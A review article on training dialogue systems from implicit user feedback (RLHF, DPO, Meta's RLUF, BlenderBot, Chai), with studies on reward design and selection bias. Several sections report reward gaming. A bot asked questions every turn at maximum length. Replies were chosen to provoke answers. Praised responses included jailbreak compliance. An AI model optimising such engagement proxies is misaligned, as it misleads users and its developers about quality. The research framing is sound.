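# Reinforcement learning from implicit user feedback in dialogue systems: reward design, preference drift and online adaptation

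## How a dialogue system learns from reward

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text. Examples include telephone enquiry lines, voice assistants and chatbots built on large language models. Reinforcement learning trains such a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from implicit user feedback, the reward comes from users' behaviour, such as rephrasing a question that got a poor answer, saying thank you, carrying on talking or closing the window. Each of these gives some information about the response just before it.

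User feedback is any signal about a response that comes from the person using the system. It is explicit when the user deliberately judges the response, with a thumbs-down or a star rating, and implicit when the judgment has to be inferred from the user's behaviour. The chatbots of the early 2020s learned mostly from paid annotators who compared pairs of responses. User feedback costs less than annotation and comes from the people the system is meant to serve. But a user who keeps talking may be satisfied or stuck, and a response that pleases a user now can still be bad for them.

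### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes any task in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the situation in which the system must act, the action is what it does, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. In a conversation, the state is the history so far, the action is the next response, and the policy is the language model itself. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that the whole history can always serve as the state, though that state may be too large to work with. Even a full transcript does not contain the user's actual goal, or whether the advice worked once the user tried it.

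Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward over the conversation:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\,\big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the number to maximise, $r_1$ is the reward for the system's first response, $r_2$ is the reward for its second, and so on. $T$ is the number of exchanges, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The horizon is how far ahead the sum reaches. If the conversation has no fixed end, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten exchanges.

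Suppose someone tells a cooking assistant that their bread did not rise and asks what went wrong. A real model could write a vast number of replies, but this example uses only two. One lists nine possible causes, and the other asks how old the yeast was. The policy gives the list a probability of 0.6 and the question 0.4. The system samples replies at those rates, and a scoring procedure gives the list a reward of 0.2 and the question 1.0. The expected reward is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52. The list scored below that average and the question scored above it, so the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the list less likely and the question more likely. After one step the two probabilities might be near 0.5 each, which raises the expected reward to about 0.60. Because the same parameters produce every reply, the change also affects how the model answers questions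 about cakes, and perhaps questions on unrelated subjects such as tax.

The step used only the two scores, not the reason the question scored higher or anything that happened afterwards. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that language-model training usually treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, with a horizon of one. If a user thanks the system for a reply that causes confusion five turns later, the reply therefore keeps its full reward.

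### Rewards from annotators' comparisons

The 0.2 and the 1.0 have to come from somewhere. People give unreliable absolute scores and are better at saying which of two things they prefer, so in the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those choices to scores:

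$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the bread example, the scores differ by 0.8, so annotators should prefer the question about 69% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, the score. Training adjusts these scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$. The trained model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

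It remains a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a judgment that nobody has made. For that reason developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

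The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training, $x$ is the prompt together with any earlier conversation, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In the bread example, with the same two scores, the best policy asks about the yeast 60% of the time at $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

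Rafailov and colleagues then turned that formula round. If the reward fixes the best policy, one can also read the reward off the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

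$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It gives the most weight to pairs that the policy, measured against the reference model, still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. In their tests on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, it matched or beat reinforcement learning.

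### Stale data and over-optimisation

DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which becomes outdated as the model changes. After enough updates, the model writes replies unlike any in the dataset, with new faults that no annotator has had the chance to mark down. Many developers therefore collect new comparisons during training. On-policy data are conversations produced by the version of the model being trained. Lambert says the training recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, includes a stage with about a million on-policy preference pairs. Feedback from live users is on-policy by default, provided that developers train on it before the model changes.

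The other standing problem is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but at any given divergence it raised the proxy score with no measurable gain in the gold score.

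How far a policy can usefully be optimized against the proxy depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence. So $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, and doubling $K$ requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Their experiments, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, but the judge was again a model. Results could well be worse with comparisons from people, and worse still with the behaviour of people who never agreed to judge anything.

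### Why developers want users' own signals

Annotation is slow and costs money. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. A popular assistant receives that many messages in well under an hour, and its users react to its replies without being paid.

The better argument for learning from users is that annotators follow written guidelines users have never seen, and judge answers to questions that other people asked. An annotator can see that a bread recipe is clear, for example, but only the user who bakes it knows whether the bread rose. Writing about Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the annotator method depends on annotators being representative of users, an assumption that breaks down once a system serves a very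 large public.

Annotators' data are convenient because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, which is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model requires. A user normally sees only one answer and may not react to it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that user signals are often sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial. A system that learns from users also has less room for trial and error, since people who get a run of experimental answers can leave. Gazi and colleagues stress this constraint for every system that learns from people.

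### From telephone lines to language models

Learning from users is in fact the older idea. In the 1990s researchers had telephone systems for train times and email, and plenty of ways to measure them, but no agreed way of trading one measure against another. One system might complete more tasks while its rival took half as many turns. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed letting user satisfaction set the exchange rate. Researchers collect satisfaction ratings for a batch of conversations, then fit a linear regression that predicts the ratings from task success and from "dialogue costs" such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding:

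$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ is task success corrected for chance, the $c_i$ are the costs, and $\mathcal{N}$ puts them all on a common scale. Once the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are known, the formula can predict user ratings from these measures, so nobody needs to collect them any more. Walker and colleagues rightly warned against applying a formula fitted on one system to others. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that how well such a formula predicted satisfaction on other systems varied widely, and that the framework could not distinguish between groups of users.

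In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) used such a formula as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. The regression, fitted to 219 training conversations with 73 callers, explained 39% of the variation in satisfaction. It gave a positive weight to rejections, where the system told a caller that it had not understood. A regression weight describes a correlation with the other measures held fixed, so this does not show that callers liked rejections. But a system trained on the formula is still rewarded for them.

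NJFun, which suggested outings in New Jersey, learned from callers more directly. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, described the full transcript as an "obvious but impractical" choice of state and reduced it to seven features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence and how often the system had already asked. This left 62 states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions, such as confirming what the caller had said or moving on. In 311 training calls by 54 people, the system chose at random. The researchers counted which states followed which actions, then worked backwards from the end of the call, valuing each action by the best choices it tended to lead to. The reward at the end was 1 for a database query that matched the set task exactly and −1 otherwise. With the learned policy, 21 new callers completed 64%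 of their tasks, against 52% in training (p = 0.059). Their ratings of the system did not change significantly, which makes this an early case of training that improved the rewarded outcome but not users' opinion of the system. The evidence is modest, because the callers were AT&T employees working through scripted errands.

NJFun could check success because the experimenters had set the errands, but real users' goals are not known in advance. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with a phone line for restaurants in Cambridge, England. The system earned 20 points for a successful call, minus one per turn. A reward model, trained alongside the policy during live calls, estimated success from the conversation. The system asked the caller for a rating only when that estimate was uncertain,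 about 150 times in 850 calls. Over the last 350 of those calls, users reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a policy trained on every raw rating. The callers were paid crowd workers, and their raw ratings were noisy because they forgot parts of their task or answered carelessly. However, among the calls where the system did not ask for a rating, the reward model identified only about half of those that users considered failures.

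Language models removed much of this hand-building because they could take the whole transcript as input and respond with any text, rather than choose between two sensible options picked by an engineer. Lambert traces their training method, which came from outside dialogue research, from a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of programs playing Atari games, through the first language models trained on human preferences in 2019, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. In this method, paid annotators replace callers as the source of reward, and the horizon is shorter. NJFun's reward came at the end of the call and was credited to choices as far back as the opening greeting, while the standard RLHF reward is given for one response, before the user has replied.

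## What user behaviour reveals about a response

Developers who derive rewards from user behaviour have to decide what each action implies about the response before it. Developers of search engines and recommender systems have faced this problem for decades, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) calls implicit feedback an important, perhaps the most important, signal for training their ranking models. Search engines mostly record clicks, while dialogue systems also receive the user's next message, which may contain a correction, a complaint or a thank-you. But people write such messages to get something done, and seldom to rate the system.

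### Judgments given on purpose and judgments inferred

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also separates explicit from implicit feedback by whether the user gives it deliberately. Pressing a button is explicit, while gestures, gaze and ordinary talk are implicit. In the paper's technical version of the distinction, a fixed rule can turn explicit feedback into a reward (thumbs-up equals 1), whereas implicit feedback needs a statistical model to interpret it.

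Some signals are hard to classify as implicit or explicit. Han and colleagues call Meta's Love Reactions implicit, but a user has to press and hold a message and then choose the heart, which makes the feedback explicit on either test. The implicit label is still partly justified, because a user may send a heart to return affection or say goodbye rather than to rate the response. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. Their training data also give a 0 to every response without a heart, although no user gave those zeros on purpose.

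Papers disagree about whether typed remarks are explicit or implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, describe "thank you" and "that's wrong" as explicit cues because they refer directly to the response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same categories but call them implicit. It makes more sense to group "that's wrong" with the implicit signals. Although users type it deliberately, they usually do so to get a better answer, and a program must find it in running text before anyone can train on it.

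### The next message

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback in the user's next message into five types. In 223 English conversations, one of the researchers found 101 instances: 37 in which the user rephrased the request, 24 in which they asked for something the answer left out, 18 in which they pointed out an error and said how to fix it, 13 in which they pointed out an error without saying more, and 9 in which they confirmed that the answer was good. Positive feedback is rarer because, unlike the other types, it doesn't help the user get a better answer.

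A follow-up is harder to interpret when it refines a good answer. Someone who receives a chart and writes "could you label the y-axis?" may be happy with the chart, but Liu and colleagues count such requests as a sign that it fell short. These requests do sometimes signal dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, replied "SHORTER" to the result, and marked it as unsatisfactory. Another user could have sent the same reply while trimming a draft they liked.

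Saito and colleagues tested how well a program could infer those private judgements from the user's next message. On their measure, which rewards ranking the dissatisfied messages above the others, random guessing scores 17.8% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The best classifier reached about 33%. The same kind of classifier reached 32% when it saw only the system's response, without the user's reaction. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted without task-specific training, also scored low, but it did better with the user's message (26%) than with the response (20%).

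Changes of subject caused some of the errors. In one exchange about programming, the assistant explained a search function and the user then pasted in the name of the next function. The GPT-based classifiers, when given both messages, labelled this as dissatisfaction, although the user had not marked the response. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which trains on follow-up messages, uses a prompt that counts moving on to the next stage as positive, but instructs the model to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral. Two developers could therefore give the same message opposite rewards.

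People find this difficult too. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large usage study, gives a kappa of 0.13 for the quality of an interaction as a whole.

### Continuing, leaving and staying silent

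Suppose two people ask the cooking assistant why their bread did not rise. One learns that old yeast is the likely cause, closes the window and buys a fresh packet. The other gets a list of nine possible causes and gives up. Both logs contain one question, one answer and no reply. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed about 6,300 conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. A third of these contained only one user message, and the researchers had to leave them out because they judged each response by the sentiment of the user's next message.

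Conversation length is also ambiguous. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Part of that gap may exist because longer conversations offer more chances to complain, but it also fits with developers repeatedly trying and failing to fix a bug. On an app that people use for company, an hour-long conversation may well mean that they are enjoying themselves. If so, rewarding longer conversations would suit the companionship app but not the developer tool.

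Metz and colleagues suggest that where feedback is voluntary, a user's silence can count as tacit agreement, whereas Meta scores it as zero. Neither reading is reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a dataset from a 2019 chatbot in which annotators marked 48 errors in 100 conversations, while users gave feedback only 11 times. Users must have let most of those errors pass without comment, either because they missed them or because they did not think complaining would help.

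A reaction such as a thumbs-down applies to one particular response, whereas a return visit depends on the user's whole experience with the product, along with habit, the alternatives and whether a new problem has come up. Someone whose problem is solved for good has no reason to return. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between a developer's average sentiment over four weeks and whether they used the assistant in the next four. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a response than reactions are.

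### An early test on BlenderBot

Meta released BlenderBot, a social chatbot, to the public in 2022. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these signals using 3.1 million of the bot's messages and users' replies to them. For each signal, the researchers labelled every bot message good or bad. The simplest rule was to label a message good if the user replied at all. Other rules required a reply of at least 5 or 20 words, or a reply of at least 5 words that a classifier rated as positive, non-negative or joyful. The researchers then trained a model to predict each label from the conversation so far.

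BlenderBot, which was not retrained, wrote 20 candidate replies, and the prediction model chose the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies in 200 conversations, with five workers judging each pair. A language model also checked both sets for undesirable qualities. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

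| Signal used to choose the reply | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Reply of 5+ words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 13.0% |
| Reply of 20+ words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Non-negative reply, 5+ words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Positive reply, 5+ words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
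| Joyful reply, 5+ words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

Choosing messages that people were likely to answer produced the largest share of controversial replies and no gain in quality. Pang and colleagues suspect that provoking people makes them more likely to write back. Crowdworkers liked the replies chosen by the 20-word rule best, but those replies were also more often unfriendly. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, though the researchers point out that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Every signal also made the bot ask for information more often.

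Only the gains for 20-word and joyful replies were significant at the 5% level. The percentages come from 200 replies each, so the rise in unfriendliness from 9.0% to 12.5% amounts to seven replies. The drop in controversy under the joy rule, from 34 replies to 17, is better supported. Picking the best of 20 candidates is also a fairly weak form of optimisation, so a policy trained at length to get replies could provoke people much more.

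### Who reacts

The users who produce any of these signals may differ from those who don't. The Google developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), people with a strong opinion of a product, good or bad, use its feedback button more than people with a neutral one. Asking every user for a rating changes the bias but doesn't remove it, because the request prompts some users to respond and annoys others.

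The resulting error can reverse a comparison. Suppose a company tries a warm, chatty style on 10,000 users and a plain style on another 10,000. In each group, 1,000 expressive users rate 20% of answers and 9,000 quiet users rate 1%. All ratings are honest, and people are as likely to rate an answer they like as one they dislike.

| | Expressive users who like it | Quiet users who like it | All users who like it | Thumbs-up among ratings |
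|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm style | 80% | 50% | 53% | 71% |
| Plain style | 40% | 70% | 67% | 49% |

Each style receives 290 ratings, 200 from expressive users and 90 from quiet ones. The warm style gets 205 thumbs-up (160 from expressive users and 45 from quiet ones), and the plain style gets 143 (80 and 63). The company therefore adopts the warm style, even though more of its users like the plain one. With ten times as many users, it would reach the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

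Let $Y=1$ if a user is satisfied and $R=1$ if that user gives a rating. The average rating estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=1]$, but the company wants $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. If it can tell the two kinds of user apart, it can correct the estimate by weighting each kind's average rating by that kind's share of all users. For the warm style, this gives 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%, the true satisfaction rate.

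Users are more likely to rate an answer when something has gone wrong, so raw ratings can understate satisfaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a deployed system whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, while the corrected estimate was 83%. In a simulation where the true quality was known, raw ratings missed it by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's correction, which groups conversations by topic, came within 4 to 13 points, but only when it was given a rough idea of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. Without that information, the errors were 22 to 33 points, because the same ratings could come from a good system whose dissatisfied users rate more often or from a worse system whose users are equally likely to rate whether satisfied or not.

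Implicit signals cover more people than explicit ratings do. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But negative turns outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, and users who needed nothing beyond the first answer never wrote a second message. A reward based on follow-ups therefore mostly reflects conversations in which the user needed something more after the first answer.

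### Feedback in the WildChat and LMSYS logs

Liu and colleagues examined what this means for training. They used two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors try out and compare models. They read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' five types of feedback or as containing none.

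In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The LMSYS figures probably overstate how common feedback is, because the 75 LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier annotators had already found it. The 34 WildChat conversations were a random sample, and the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was then used to detect feedback automatically in a larger set of logs. In the fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. The rest of the study relies on its labels, so a good part of the training data was mislabelled.

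Refusals did not explain the complaints. Fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, and the rate was about the same whether users then praised the model, complained or did neither. Praise was the more troubling signal. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and in LMSYS they were also the vaguest and least demanding. The researchers read these requests and found many users praising a model for complying with a jailbreak, an attempt to persuade it to ignore its safety rules, so rewarding praised responses would also reward some of this compliance.

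Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints, and tested whether it helps to use what the user said as well as the fact that the user was unhappy. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 20,000 criticised responses twice, first given only the original request, and then also given the old response and the user's complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of rewrites or the other. They tested the trained models on MTBench, which has 80 short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and come from real users.

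| Model and source of conversations | MTBench: request only | MTBench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints raised scores in three of the four MTBench comparisons but lowered them in all four on WildBench. Rewrites of randomly chosen responses gave the highest WildBench score every time, so concentrating on criticised responses did not help there either. A cruder method, which made praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score below the untrained model's.

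Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations but don't test them. Targeted corrections may help only with easier questions, or the difference may depend on how fully the questions are specified. A rewrite that uses the complaint adds things the user had not yet asked for, so a model trained on it learns to guess what users want but haven't said. This helps when a question is short and vague, but does harm when the question already contains detailed instructions. Their other results fit the second explanation better. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewrite for LMSYS, it rated the one that used the complaint higher 48% of the time if its input included the complaint, and 19% of the time if its input included only the original request.

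Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that language models acting as judges can miss the improvements that user feedback produces. They made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of error, and asked models to repair them with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. In cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that version just 55% of the time for the large model's answers and 81% for the small one's. With 1,000 real complaints the figures were 34% and 54%, although there the test of whether a revision had solved the problem agreed only weakly with human checks (kappa 0.24).

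Language-model judges overlook real corrections, so benchmark scores may understate the value of feedback. This cannot fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, because the same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks with the same instructions and favoured the complaints on one of them.

The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 48% should. In one of their examples of a complaint that should not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it has to be vegan. An assistant should remember this about that user, but a general model trained on it would start leaving cheese out of pasta recipes for everyone.

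## Turning a signal into a reward

To train on user reactions, developers have to choose which reaction to use, decide how to label responses that drew no reaction, fit a model to score new responses, divide the credit among earlier turns, and weigh the resulting score against other aims such as safety. Han and colleagues explain how Meta made these choices in 2025 for its assistant, Meta AI. They call the method reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF) and detail what went wrong with it.

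### Choosing the signal

Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction, which it measured by retention. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from each user's first day on Meta AI whether that user would be active again 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent that first day. Users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of responses had 1.08 times the odds of returning. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 1.05 times as high, and for thumbs-down, 0.93 times.

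The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A user with a 20% chance of returning has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.08 gives 0.27, or a chance of about 21.3%. That is a small change for a very large difference in behaviour, since users attach hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues call all three associations statistically significant but give no margins of error, so hearts may not predict retention better than thumbs-up. They also admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

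An older study, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), compared signals by training a separate bot on each. The researchers put more than 40 dialogue models online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and later computed several rewards from the same logs. Crowdworkers then chatted with the new bots and rated them out of 7. The bot trained on the sentiment of users' replies scored 2.47 for quality, compared with 2.20 for conversation length, 2.14 for users' up and down votes, and 1.96 for laughter, which the researchers measured by counting "ha"s. All four scores are low, and each has a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.4, so the order is tentative. The researchers attribute the result for votes to how rarely users voted, even when instructed to.

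Another of their rewards depended only on what the bot said, and gave it credit for asking questions. Without a KL penalty, a bot trained on the combined rewards asked a question at every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible, cheerful sentences. They drew more of the rewarded reactions than the model they started from, but their quality ratings were no higher.

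Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, ran a similar comparison on a commercial app from Chai Research, where people talk to bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. One reward model predicted whether the user would carry on talking. A second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score, without any change to the chatbot's parameters. Each version went to a separate group of new users for thirty days, alongside a group with no reward model.

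| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. They are also relative, so if 10% of users would have stayed anyway, a 30% increase means 13% stayed. Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations most, but rewarding replies that users accepted raised retention about twice as much and barely lengthened conversations. According to the paper's summary, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But in the test that measured both, the group with the 30% rise had conversations only 16.8% longer.

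### One robot, three rewards

A field experiment in a Japanese shopping mall shows how much the choice of reward can change what a system learns. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed a robot beside the mall's floor maps to give directions. It had six speech policies, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, the same algorithm chose among these policies under three rewards in turn. Under one, the robot succeeded if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7. Under another, it succeeded if the conversation ended with a farewell or thanks, and under the third, if the visitor and robot each took at least two turns.

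The algorithm was Thompson sampling. For each speech policy, it counts successes and failures, randomly draws a success rate consistent with those counts, and uses the policy with the highest draw. Draws for a policy with few trials vary widely, so the robot still tries it occasionally. It rarely retries policies with poor records.

| Speech policy | Ended with farewell or thanks | Lasted at least two turns |
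|---|---|---|
| Normal, concise | 39% (58 of 148) | 56% (55 of 99) |
| Fast, concise | 39% (44 of 114) | 44% (12 of 27) |
| Normal, detailed | 36% (38 of 105) | 50% (9 of 18) |
| Slow, concise | 33% (32 of 96) | 60% (118 of 198) |
| Fast, detailed | 0% (0 of 8) | 60% (70 of 117) |
| Slow, detailed | 0% (0 of 9) | 25% (2 of 8) |

When visitors' ratings were the reward, the robot used detailed speech at normal speed in half of its encounters, although concise speech at normal speed had the highest success rate by the end, at 63%. The reward signals differed most for fast, detailed speech, which never produced a polite ending but kept people talking as well as any other style. Song and colleagues suggest that long answers open new topics, which makes a polite ending less likely.

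Many of the other differences are too small to matter. Four policies scored within six points of each other on polite endings. Normal, concise speech came first on two rewards and within about four points of first on the third, so an operator unsure which reward to trust could have chosen that style. Testing the rewards at different times or on different floors also weakens the comparison, because the visitors may have differed. Three of the researchers watched the encounters live and judged two of the three rewards by majority vote, so only the rating came from the visitors.

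### Labelling silence

Scoring silence as zero, as Meta does, lumps satisfied users who did not react together with dissatisfied ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two. In their model, a response gets a reaction only if it pleases the user and the user also bothers to react. If $p$ is the probability that the response pleases and $t$ the probability that a pleased user reacts, the reaction rate is $pt$, and

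$$P(\text{pleased}\mid\text{no reaction})=\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Suppose 60% of responses please their users, and only pleased users leave a heart. If one in ten pleased users leaves one, 57% of the responses without a heart also pleased their users. If only 0.1% of all responses get a heart, the figure is 59.96%, so a missing heart is almost no evidence that a response was bad.

A classifier trained on these labels can still learn which responses get more hearts, but it estimates $pt$, so a response can score higher by pleasing more people or by getting more of the pleased people to react. Wang and colleagues give copying as an example. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy good small talk, so a bot rewarded for copies could raise its score by giving facts to someone who wanted a chat.

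To estimate the two factors separately, the researchers train two small networks together. For each response without a reaction, they use the networks' current estimates to calculate the probabilities that the user was pleased but silent, displeased but otherwise inclined to react, or displeased and not inclined to react anyway. They then train both networks on these probabilities instead of a flat 0, and repeat the cycle. They tested the method on public datasets of rated responses by simulating users who react only sometimes and measuring how well each method recovered the hidden ratings. On the UltraFeedback dataset, treating silence as dislike gave an R² of 0.15 (1 would be perfect), while their method reached 0.52. The advantage was greatest when only 10% of pleased users reacted, the lowest rate they tried, and Meta's hearts are probably much rarer than that.

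With real logs, this method faces the same ambiguity that Morandi and Viswanathan found in ratings. If a response pleases 80% of users and a tenth of those react, 8% of all users react, the same share as if it had pleased 40% and a fifth of those had reacted. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the hidden probabilities are right, but developers cannot confirm those estimates from reaction counts alone. They would need other evidence, such as a survey of a random sample of users who did not react.

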